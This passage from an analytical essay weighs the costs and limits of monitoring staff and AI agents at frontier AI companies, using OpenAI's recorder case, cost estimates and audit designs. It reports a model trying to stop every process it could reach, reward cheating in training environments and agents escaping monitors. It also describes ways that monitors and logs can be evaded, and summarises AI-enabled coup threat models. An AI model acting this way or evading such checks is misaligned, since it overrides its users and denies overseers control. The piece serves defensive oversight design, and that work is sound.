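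Antena 3 attributes the 160 hours of audio to the recorder behind the television, but the device can't have recorded that much in the two days that OpenAI says it was there. OpenAI also recovered no files from its memory card. Unless OpenAI is wrong about when the engineer installed the device, most of the audio must have come from another recorder or another period. It's also unclear how much of the audio is from OpenAI, because a prosecutor counted 540 recordings but said only that dozens of them captured the company's meetings.

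### How OpenAI found the recorder

OpenAI found the recorder during a regular sweep of the conference room, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding a ‘sophisticated recording device’* (2026). None of the accounts mentions an earlier alert about Alfozan's use of AI tools, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether there was one. A regular sweep would have happened without an alert, so staff most likely found the recorder without help from usage monitoring. A monitor may still have flagged one of his questions without anyone following up.

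OpenAI deserves credit for a sweep that found the recorder within two days. But if the allegation about the rest of September is right, the searches missed other recordings for weeks, or Alfozan made them in rooms that OpenAI didn't search. He could have made some with a device he carried in and out.

OpenAI wrote on X on 13 October that it had identified the employee who planted the recorder and had "used our models to understand the device and where it had come from." Tom's Guide points out that OpenAI hasn't said a model identified Alfozan independently, although many readers took the post to mean that a model had found the culprit.

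Adam Pilton, a cybersecurity adviser, told Cybernews in *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee* that "the key investigative work was done by a human", though the models may have helped. He also suggested that OpenAI saw a chance to advertise its products, and that its staff may have destroyed fingerprints or DNA by handling the recorder. These are informed guesses, since Pilton doesn't appear to have seen the company's evidence.

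The published evidence partly supports him. Cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room eight times in September, according to Kikar HaShabbat, and anyone who opened his bag on 5 October would have found a similar recorder next to his ID. But a model could have helped earlier by recognising the circuit board, or by searching weeks of workplace questions for people interested in executives' meetings. It would matter a lot whether OpenAI suspected Alfozan before 5 October, but the company hasn't published when it first suspected him. The new camera doesn't settle this, because investigators could have installed it to find a suspect or to confirm one.

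In the same post, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This is consistent with the November filing, which concerns conversations and a business document. Someone can record a meeting about a secret project without opening the project's files.

### Prevention and reconstruction

A question an employee asks the tool can be nearly useless before a crime but valuable after it. Suppose 400 employees asked about meeting rooms in August and September, and one of them was planning to hide a recorder. A reviewer who questioned all 400 would bother 399 innocent people and might not recognise the guilty one. Once somebody finds a recorder in a room, investigators can check which of the 400 asked about that room, who couldn't book it and who appeared on nearby cameras. They might have two or three names by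 the end of the day, and could then look for stronger evidence.

The Alfozan case is reasonable evidence that usage records can help reconstruct events. Prosecutors used Alfozan's workplace questions to argue that he had studied the company's rooms and meetings before OpenAI found the recorder. If the company had kept those questions for only 30 days, it would have lost the first two weeks of them by 30 September. The records can't establish what he intended, and his lawyers will presumably argue that he asked the questions out of curiosity.

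The case offers much less support for monitoring as a means of prevention. No published account shows that anyone stopped or questioned Alfozan because of what he asked an AI tool. OpenAI might have prevented more by hiding executives' calendars from people who didn't need them, locking the conference room and searching it more often.

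## What monitoring costs research

Hiding a calendar from people who don't need it puts almost no burden on a company. Reading every session and restricting the strongest models is much more burdensome, including for honest staff. Review uses computing power, false alarms interrupt people's work, and staff have to wait for access. Teams may also share less with each other, and employees may trust the company less.

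| Cost | Best available figure | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for review | About 20% of the computing that the company monitors | Company statement (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Interrupted sessions | No published count; 1,000 hours a week in the example below | Argument, using invented numbers |
| Waiting for access | A 59.2% fall in computing on OpenAI's strongest models the week after it tightened its rules | Company measurement |
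| Less sharing between teams | None | Argument |
| Loss of trust | Slightly more stress and slightly less job satisfaction | Research measurement, in other kinds of workplace |

None of these figures measures the effect of monitoring employees at an AI company, so each is only a rough guide.

### Computing power for review

In August 2026 OpenAI estimated the overhead of its new monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference compute is the computing used to run a model, rather than to adjust it during training. The estimate covers all use of Astra with tools, as well as reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. OpenAI said the overhead varies substantially between workloads but gave no range.

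The 20% figure is relative to the computing used for the inference that OpenAI monitors. If a company has 1,000 chips and 300 of them run monitored inference, the monitors need about 60 more, or 6% of the cluster. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the figure as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which would be true only if monitored inference took up nearly all of the cluster's computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the actual share. OpenAI says it won't pass the cost on to customers.

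It's also unclear how well the 20% applies to monitoring employees. Much of the monitored work is training and testing, with no employee giving instructions. Staff sessions in Codex now skip the small classifiers and go straight to a model that reads each session, which may raise or lower the cost per session.

If the figure did hold for staff sessions, monitoring would add $480 a day for the median OpenAI researcher, based on October usage of $2,400 a day at customer prices. That comes to $120,000 over 250 working days, about four times what it would have added at mid-August usage. OpenAI's real costs are presumably lower than its prices, but the cost of monitoring grows with the amount of work the agents do, even if the company hires nobody.

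Looking for dishonest staff may add little to the work of monitoring AI agents. If a model already reads a session to check the agent, the company can have it check for signs of theft at the same time. Most of the extra work would come from investigating the additional flags.

### A pause that the user can dismiss

The monitor that OpenAI described in July 2026 for its long-running model can interrupt work more visibly, by pausing a session while someone is waiting for the result. It pauses the session if the agent seems to be bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary, and the user then decides whether the agent may continue.

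OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model had tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out.

The first version of the monitor was "deliberately conservative", which presumably means it paused sessions readily. OpenAI says it has since tuned the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening it. OpenAI hasn't published how many pauses were unnecessary before or after the tuning, so outsiders can't tell how much these interruptions fell or whether the monitor now misses more.

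The invented company with 4,000 staff gives a sense of scale. Suppose each employee has one false pause a week, and each pause costs 15 minutes:

4,000 pauses × 0.25 hours = 1,000 hours a week

1,000 hours ÷ 40 hours per job = 25 full-time jobs

That is about 0.6% of the company's working time. One false pause per person is plausible because the first check in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 1,000 sessions a day, or 5,000 in a five-day week. If the company waited for the second check before pausing sessions, there would be only 20 false pauses a day, and the loss would fall to 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. But the agent would keep working while the second check ran.

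Some staff would also lose far more time than the average. When both checks performed poorly on authorised security tests, those tests produced 200 of the 212 remaining false flags each day. If the company employs 200 security engineers, each would have about five false pauses a week, while everyone else would have roughly one a year. Security engineers would therefore have the most reason to object to the monitoring.

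Fifteen minutes is only a guess. An engineer running four agents may lose almost no time when one pauses, because they can turn to the other three. But an agent that pauses at two in the morning may do nothing until its user wakes up. Even a short interruption can delay the user for longer than the pause itself if they have to remember what the agent was doing.

This kind of pause works well against an agent's mistakes because the user knows what she wanted. If the agent has started searching other people's machines, she can see that she didn't ask for that and stop the agent. The monitor doesn't need to understand her project perfectly, since she can correct its mistakes.

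When a monitor asks the user to confirm a suspicious action, a disloyal user can simply approve it. Suppose an engineer tells his agent to copy another team's files into private storage. The monitor pauses the session and asks whether to continue, and he says yes. He has also learned which action triggered the alarm, so he can try different wording or fewer files next time. If an intruder controls the account, the intruder gets the alert and the account's owner may never hear about it.

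Monitoring can guard against the user only if someone else decides whether a paused session continues. But if a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of the 4,000 false pauses, the company would need another 25 full-time staff, and employees would have to wait for a reviewer. The company can let users dismiss most pauses and require a reviewer only for actions such as accessing model weights or sending files outside the company. It should still record every dismissal so that it can look more closely at a user who dismisses ten similar warnings in a week.

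OpenAI and Anthropic use stricter methods elsewhere. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. Anthropic built a classifier for its evaluations that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm there wastes a whole test run, which is reasonable when the model being tested has no cyber safeguards but would be very frustrating in an everyday coding assistant.

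### Review after the session

The company could instead let staff finish their work and have reviewers check the flagged sessions afterwards. Honest staff would lose almost no time, since most would never know that a monitor had flagged them. Reviewers would have about as many cases to read, but they could choose which to read first, and no engineer would be waiting for each answer.

| Method | Time that honest staff lose each week | When the company can act | Use against a disloyal employee |
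|---|---|---|---|
| Pause that the user can dismiss | 1,000 hours | During the session | Very little, because he can continue |
| Pause that a second person must lift | 1,000 hours, plus 1,000 hours of reviewers' time and any waiting | During the session | Can stop him, if the monitor flags him |
| Review after the session | Almost none | After the session | Provides evidence and can stop the next session |

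Late review does little harm if the company can still reverse what happened. A reviewer can check an agent's faulty code later, as long as nobody has put it into use. Attacks on other organisations and attempts to copy model weights need immediate review. Even immediate review may not stop an employee from stealing information through an agent's summary, because the employee may have read the summary before a monitor could pause the agent. Preventing that requires stopping the agent from opening the files it would summarise.

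A faster alert helps only if someone responds to it. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June, and the break-in at Hugging Face still happened two weeks later. A company that ignores its alerts interrupts its staff's work and still risks the incidents that monitoring is meant to prevent.

### Waiting for access

Nobody has published how long employees at AI companies wait for permission to use a model. The closest measurement is the 59.2% fall in computing on Astra-class models in the week after OpenAI tightened its rules in August. Researchers moved some of that work to other models, so the figure doesn't measure how much they lost overall.

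OpenAI has given no total for the wider cost, but it said that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved work to more isolated environments and stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks in August. The pause in September added 11 days.

These delays came mainly from containing agents, so checking employees' permissions would delay research less. Restrictions can also delay safety work. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority when it moved workloads to the new environments, which means some of that research had been waiting.

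Some delays also save time later. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks its models train on, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them, including broken tasks and tasks in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. Researchers would otherwise have kept training models on these. A company estimating the time lost to such a freeze should subtract the time it would have spent repairing the damage later.

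When access is granted individually, the harm from a delay depends on what people can do while they wait. A researcher who waits two days for a reduced-safeguard model may write up an earlier experiment in the meantime, but an engineer who waits two hours during a break-in may lose the chance to stop it. The company can measure this with little effort by recording when each request arrived, when someone decided it and whether the work had to stop.

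### Less sharing between teams

OpenAI's information tenting, which limits people to projects they are cleared for, shows how restricting information can lead researchers to repeat failed work. A researcher outside the o1 project who had already tried one of its ideas and failed might never have learned that the group was about to repeat her experiment.

There is no figure for how often this happens, and the case for an open research culture is based on argument rather than measurement. Companies would also struggle to isolate the effect. For example, OpenAI's researchers now take fewer technical problems to colleagues because they ask agents instead, so a fall in messages between teams might have nothing to do with security.

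Research on ordinary workplaces offers some indirect support. *A study on the positive and negative effects of different supervisor monitoring* cites work linking supervisors' monitoring to less creativity and knowledge sharing, but also research in which close monitoring made people's roles clearer and improved their performance. Both findings concern supervisors who watch how people work, while a security team may never speak to most of the people whose sessions it checks.

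Access restrictions probably reduce sharing more than monitoring does, because researchers can't share material they have no access to. Monitoring could even make a company more open, since it may be willing to let more teams read a project's documents if it can see who reads them. This works less well for model weights, because a single theft could be disastrous.

### Loss of trust

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. But the researchers are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. The fear they describe also came from an investigation and the dismissals, not from routine monitoring of AI use.

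The best measurements of how monitoring affects staff come from other workplaces. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 63 studies with 70 separate samples. Some studies compared people with and without monitoring, and others asked employees how much monitoring they experienced.

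| Outcome | Samples | People, approximately | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Squaring it shows that only about 1% of the variation in stress goes along with monitoring. The correlation was 0.16 in real workplaces and zero in laboratory studies. This difference makes sense, because a laboratory task such as putting pegs in a box for five minutes doesn't affect a student's career.

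In these studies, monitored staff engaged in slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting time online and breaking workplace rules. They may have resented the distrust, but employers with more misconduct may also be more likely to monitor. Nearly all of the studies took place in real workplaces, where it's hard to separate the two explanations. They also provide little evidence about misconduct as rare as selling trade secrets.

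A larger meta-analysis reached similar conclusions. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and found that monitoring was associated with more stress. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

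Results sometimes differ between studies. In *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025) collected data from 223 employees in China at two points in time and found that monitoring meant to develop staff and monitoring meant to prevent problems were both associated with better performance. One study of this size shouldn't outweigh dozens of others, but the average can hide differences between workplaces.

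### How far the studies apply to AI researchers

Most of this research is about employers monitoring job performance, which is quite different from a security team looking for stolen files. Many of the field studies took place in call centres, and half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier.

Some of the differences suggest that security monitoring would do less harm. Monitoring was more strongly associated with lower job satisfaction where employees had performance targets, with a correlation of −0.25 compared with −0.08 where they had none. Where the system gave people feedback, monitoring was also more strongly associated with lower satisfaction and higher stress. A security monitor sets no targets and normally gives employees no feedback unless something looks wrong. This supports keeping transcripts out of performance reviews, since using them there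 would turn a security system into the kind of monitoring associated with the worst results.

Other differences point the opposite way. A transcript reveals more about a researcher's thinking than a count of phone calls reveals about a clerk, and a flag can lead to questions about theft rather than productivity. *The algorithmic management paradox* reports experimental evidence that monitoring by an algorithm can reduce people's sense of autonomy and increase their resistance more than equivalent monitoring by a person. Staff may therefore dislike having a model read most sessions more than they would dislike a human reviewer, even if the company uses the model to protect their privacy.

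The finding about performance is the hardest to apply to research. The studies often measured things like speed or accuracy on a simple task, or supervisors' ratings of call-centre staff. A researcher's most valuable work might be one good idea in a year. If monitoring made her slightly less willing to ask an odd question, none of these measures would show the loss.

Monitoring may also affect who wants to work at the company. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* summarises a 2017 study in which people were less likely to accept a job at a company with heavy monitoring. Giving them the usual justifications didn't make the company seem more ethical. But an earlier version of the larger meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that staff had better attitudes where employers monitored more openly and less invasively. Reading less of its staff's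 exchanges with models would therefore probably help an AI company more than explaining its monitoring better.

Monitoring would probably reduce trust among staff modestly, and more if they see colleagues lose their jobs for unclear reasons. A company could measure this by surveying staff anonymously before and after it changes its monitoring. If it introduced the change in a few departments first, it could compare them with the rest.

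### Engineers moved to security work

OpenAI and Anthropic have also moved people from other work to security. Most of these people built or repaired defences, so the loss of their other work is separate from the burden of monitoring.

Anthropic's security effort of April 2026 took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company reassigned about 150 product engineers, and some researchers paused their work on training models. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If each of the 150 engineers spent three months on the effort, together they would have spent about 37 years of work.

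According to a single unnamed source, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August. Neither the number of engineers nor the length of the assignment is public, so the total engineering time can't be estimated.

Much of this work would have been necessary even if neither company had read any employee's sessions. Anthropic's teams reduced standing access, replaced old infrastructure and blocked outgoing traffic. They also expanded the recording of activity on the company's machines, which helps with monitoring, but Anthropic hasn't said how much of their time that took. Counting all 150 engineers' work as monitoring would therefore exaggerate how much work monitoring requires. The engineers' work was also largely a one-off, while the false pauses in the invented company would use up 25 years of work every year.

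### Speed against security

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, described AI leaders' priorities on X, writing that competition means they "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV. The argument is that if a company slows down and its rivals don't, it loses customers, staff and influence over how the technology develops. Delays could also complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. The delays are easier to notice than the benefits of security, because honest researchers experience them every week and a prevented theft leaves nothing to see.

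The counterargument is that a theft or an incident can set a company back more than the precautions do. A thief could give a rival the lead the company gained by hurrying. An incident can also hold up the company's own research, as one did at OpenAI in 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to The Next Web.

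OpenAI's two training pauses in August and September lasted about 25 days in total. In the invented company, false pauses take up 0.6% of working time, or about two days a year. If the monitors also use 6% of the chips, and research slows in proportion, the company loses roughly another 22 days a year. OpenAI has cautioned that the supply of computing may increasingly limit how fast its experiments run, so the monitors' use of chips could slow research more than the pauses do.

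On these numbers, monitoring must prevent one 25-day stoppage a year to break even, which is a demanding standard. But most of the computing is used to watch agents, which the company would need to do anyway. If watching the staff as well adds only the two days, it breaks even by preventing one such stoppage about every 12 years.

The comparison is crude, because OpenAI's pauses affected only part of its research. Its monitors also detected the escape before the company stopped training to fix the problem, so they didn't prevent the September pause. The monitors may have prevented something worse, but nobody can quantify that.

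Theft is even harder to include in the calculation. It could erase months of a company's lead, or almost none of it if the stolen idea was about to become public anyway. The more important unknown is how much monitoring reduces the chance of theft. There is little public evidence that monitoring catches disloyal staff, so an advocate of speed can accept that theft is very harmful and still doubt that monitoring is worth the burden on research. Restricting access is easier to defend here, since an employee can't use an agent to steal a file the agent can't open.

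Competition seems to leave some room for slower work. OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic paused most new features, and both remained leading developers. But OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, which fits DePue's view that speed comes first until something goes wrong. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, told Axios that the strength of OpenAI's effort would depend partly on market pressure, The Next Web reports. A company also has too little reason to spend money on preventing harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

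### Ways to lower the cost

A company can reduce the staff time lost to monitoring most by keeping its strictest checks for the riskiest access. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 employees use reduced-safeguard models or can reach model weights, and only their pauses require a second person. Everyone else has their sessions reviewed afterwards. If each of the 200 has one false pause a week, they lose 50 hours in total and the reviewers spend another 50. That is equivalent to two and a half full-time jobs, compared with 50 if the same rule applied to all 4,000 employees. But the company could define risk too narrowly. An ordinary model connected to every team's documents can help a thief more than an unrestricted model in a sealed test environment, so the company has to consider connectors and data as well as the model.

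Approved projects would help security engineers most. An engineer describes the work once, someone approves the targets and dates, and the monitor receives the same description, so it doesn't need to pause her each time she attacks a listed system. In the earlier example, matching sessions against such records cut false cases from 212 a day to 32. If each case meant a 15-minute pause, the time lost each week would fall from 265 hours to 40. A dishonest engineer could use an approved project to hide misuse, so reviewers still need to read a sample of the sessions.

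Fast appeals shorten interruptions without reducing their number. An employee who thinks a pause is wrong should be able to reach someone with the authority to lift it, within minutes during working hours. If nobody answers in time, routine coding could resume automatically, while a session that can reach model weights should stay paused. This requires enough reviewers who are willing to reject appeals. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. A reviewer with an annoyed colleague waiting would be under even more pressure to dismiss a correct warning.

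Publishing error rates lets staff and managers see whether the other measures work, though it saves no time directly. Each month the company could report the number of pauses, how many were false, how long they lasted and which kinds of work they affected, leaving out groups so small that the figures would identify someone. It needn't reveal the rules that trigger a pause. The rate of false pauses is misleading without some measure of what the monitor misses, because the company could eliminate false pauses by never pausing anyone.

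## Checking the monitoring and those who run it

Missed misuse is harder to count than false pauses, because engineers will complain when their agents stop for no reason, but no one reports a theft that goes unnoticed. A company therefore has to search for missed misuse to learn how often its monitoring fails.

### Sessions the monitor never receives

To detect a model that somebody runs outside the model service, the company needs a count from another source, such as the hours its chips spent running models. Comparing the service's totals with its log won't reveal such a model. If the chips ran models for 100,000 hours last week and the recorded sessions account for 97,000, someone has to explain the other 3,000. Most of those hours are probably from experiments that nobody thought to connect to the log.

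The company can also list every way its staff can reach a model, including chat windows, coding tools and scripts on the computing cluster. Someone then sends a harmless request containing a unique phrase through each one and searches the transcript store for the phrase. This takes an afternoon, and the company can repeat it whenever a team builds a new tool. The test misses any route that nobody listed, so the company still needs the chip count.

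### Planted test cases

The company can test whether the monitor detects misuse by staging some. A tester with written permission asks an agent to collect another team's secrets, and the company sees whether anyone notices. The secrets should be invented documents placed among the real ones, so that nothing valuable leaks if the test goes wrong. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests. Someone outside the monitoring team keeps a copy of the permission and steps in before reviewers lock accounts or start to suspect a real colleague.

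The test cases need to vary. One tester might take everything in an evening, while another collects a few pages a week for two months. A third could cite an expired work ticket, and a fourth could imitate an intruder by using a consenting colleague's account. For each case that the monitoring misses, the company should record which step failed, because a session that never reached the log needs a different fix from one that a tired reviewer closed.

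Suppose the monitoring catches 45 of 50 planted cases. That is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. The rate also applies only to the kinds of theft the testers thought of, and a real thief may use a method that is harder to catch.

The testers should be volunteers who know they are taking part in a test. Leaving tempting files where ordinary employees will find them would test the employees' honesty instead of the monitor, and employees would trust the company much less when they found out.

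### What 300 clean sessions prove

A random sample of unflagged sessions can reveal failures that no tester imagined. Say reviewers read 300 of them and find nothing harmful. If a share p of all unflagged sessions is harmful, the chance that one random session is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that all 300 are harmless is:

(1 − p)^300

If p is 1%, meaning one unflagged session in a hundred is harmful, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so reviewers would find nothing in roughly one sample out of 20. A higher rate would make an empty sample even less likely. Statisticians therefore say that zero hits in 300 puts the harmful rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other large samples, dividing 3 by the number of sessions gives a close approximation of the 95% limit.

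With an upper limit of 1%, nearly 2,000 harmful sessions a day could still get past the monitor at the invented company, which has 200,000 sessions a day. In the earlier example, the first check actually missed one harmful session every five days, or about one in a million unflagged sessions. A company that read a fresh sample of 300 unflagged sessions every working day would find one of these missed sessions about every 13 years.

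| Harmful rate the company wants to rule out | Clean sessions it must read | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 25 years of full-time work |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 250 years of full-time work |

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful session they check. If they recognise only half, the limit for 300 clean sessions doubles to 2%.

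Reading sessions at random is therefore close to useless for finding a rare thief, but it works well for finding common failures. A filter that someone switched off by mistake, or a team that routinely pastes passwords into prompts, should turn up in the first few hundred sessions read.

Sampling works better on a small group of risky sessions. Suppose staff run 600 sessions a week with reduced-safeguard models and reviewers read 300 of them, again finding nothing. If five of the 600 were harmful, the chance of missing all five would be about 3%, so the company can be fairly confident that there were at most four. Reading all 600 would take 100 hours a week, or two to three full-time jobs, and would remove the sampling error, though reviewers could still make mistakes. That seems worthwhile for the most dangerous models.

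### How long a person takes to respond

The company should measure the time from the harmful action until someone stops it. If an agent starts copying files at 18:00 on a Friday and the monitor flags the session at 18:20, but a reviewer doesn't open the case until 9:00 on Monday, the company has taken 63 hours to respond. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack measured only how long the monitor took to flag the activity.

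An average would hide that weekend, so the company should also publish the slowest tenth of its response times. Planted tests are the best way to measure response times, because the tester knows exactly when the action took place.

The company can combine these measurements. If it records 98% of harmful sessions, flags 81% of those and responds in time to 70% of the flags, it stops this share of them:

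0.98 × 0.81 × 0.70 ≈ 0.56

So the monitoring stops a little over half of harmful sessions, and slow responses let more through than the gap in recording does. But harmful sessions aren't spread evenly. A thief who knows about the unrecorded 2% will run all his sessions there, so none of them will be recorded.

### Administrators and executives

These tests depend on the honesty of the people who run the monitoring. An administrator may be able to delete the records of her own sessions, or exclude her account from the checks by adding one line to a settings file. An executive can get around the controls without technical skill. He can approve his own request for a reduced-safeguard model, tell the security team that a project is too sensitive to record, or reassign the reviewer who keeps asking about it. These actions wouldn't look like a break-in, since he has the authority to take them.

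In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that such people could eventually do far more damage than a thief. Seizing power illegally has always required many helpers, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this obstacle, so a coup might need only a handful of people, or even one.

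They describe three ways it could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. The leaders of an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that later run weapons or government offices. Or a few people could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, break into computers, persuade the public and develop weapons until nobody could resist them. The last two begin with the access that staff have inside an AI developer.

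The paper recommends that AI companies make rules against using their models in this way and enforce them on internal use as well as on customers. It also recommends that companies audit models for secret loyalties, protect versions without safeguards from unauthorised use, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties so that no small group has sole control. Monitoring is part of enforcing the rules, and it would have to cover senior staff because they are the most able to carry out the plan.

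One objection is that today's models can't do what the argument requires. Breaking into a company's servers is much easier than commanding an army, and a government that nobody obeys has little power, however capable its software. Davidson and his co-authors are writing about future systems, so this is a reason to doubt the urgency of their argument rather than its reasoning. It may also be easier to get a chief executive to accept limits now, while they don't stop him from doing anything he wants to do.

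A second objection is that several developers have similarly capable models, so a rival's models could help defend against an attempted coup. This is reassuring as long as developers stay close. But staff already get new models before anyone outside the company, and a company whose models speed up its own research could lengthen that head start.

Two objections to the monitoring are harder to answer. Executives legitimately spend their days on secret plans, lobbying and influence, so a monitor designed to detect ambition would flag most of them every week. Attempted coups are also so rare that no sample of sessions would be enough to confirm that the monitor works. A company would do better to watch for specific actions it can identify without guessing at motive, such as switching off a log, changing a model's training without a second approval, or running thousands of agents on a project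 missing from the company's records.

The transcript store is also a source of power, because a leader could search it for people likely to object to a plan. The limits on who may search it therefore have to apply to the chief executive too.

### Limits that apply to everyone

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Records that no single person can change | An administrator hiding her own sessions | Two administrators work together, or someone prevents the recording in the first place |
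| No exemption by rank | An executive using a model unrecorded, or approving his own access | Staff make a quiet exception for the boss |
| Reports straight to the board | An executive burying a finding about himself | The board depends on him, or doesn't understand the report |

The first safeguard is the easiest to check, because codes stored on a separate computer reveal any change to the log. Organisations are increasingly expected to keep tamper-proof records. In August 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asked them to keep such records of AI agents' activity, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*.

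A rule against exemptions from monitoring is awkward to enforce because the person enforcing it usually works for the person asking for the exemption. The company can help by using software with no "do not record" setting. Some executive sessions need extra secrecy, such as those about a merger or a colleague's dismissal, but the company can still log them and restrict who reads them. With the board's agreement, it can also plant a test case in an executive's account. If the reviewers flag the case but nobody opens it, the board learns that staff may be afraid to investigate executives.

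Reports to the board matter because everyone else in the company ultimately answers to the chief executive. The head of monitoring should be able to meet board members without him, and he shouldn't be able to dismiss her without their consent. But a board that can't enforce its decision to dismiss a chief executive may hesitate to act on a worrying log. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

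Many large companies already have internal auditors for this kind of work. They check whether the company's controls work as management says they do, and they report directly to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest that auditors could examine the models themselves, the systems around them or the company's governance. Controls on staff use belong mainly in the second group, which includes access to unreleased models, usage monitoring and the response to incidents.

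Auditors are fairly well suited to checking this kind of monitoring, because skills from ordinary computer and security audits carry over well to logging and access controls. These controls also change more slowly than models. By contrast, testing a model for dangerous abilities requires scarce specialists, and the results go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues rate both the cost and the friction as medium.

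The auditors need to see sensitive material, which creates another group of insiders. The paper's options for controlling their access include tiers, a sealed room for the most sensitive records, and limits on how long and how fast an auditor can read. In-house staff pose less risk of leaks than an outside firm but may be less independent of their colleagues. In a mixed arrangement, a chief auditor inside the company would bring in outside specialists. This seems the best of the three for monitoring staff use, since outsiders have less reason to fear an executive and the chief auditor can make sure they see the right logs.

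### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Internal auditors are still paid by the company they audit. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each let outside researchers work inside the company, but on very different terms.

Earlier arrangements gave outsiders little independence. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. METR could use the model but learned almost nothing from this about how OpenAI's staff used it.

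The pilot with METR and Redwood Research went further. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, says it ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could examine OpenAI's internal code and documentation and speak to some of its technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

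OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed, so readers can't judge how much the redactions matter. The pilot revealed gaps in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed them in its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

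The researchers were looking for ways that agents could escape the monitor's attention, so the pilot did not test whether OpenAI would catch a dishonest employee. A company could use the same method to test that by giving skilled outsiders the access the researchers had and asking them to pretend to be thieves.

METR's separate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was shorter. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers had six days on site, up from the two days OpenAI initially allowed. They had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Mint reports that the inquiry's scope caused friction inside OpenAI. Its vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual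 property, while Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, worried that METR wouldn't see enough.

OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire offer less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, so employees are unlikely to use this route to complain about the company. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

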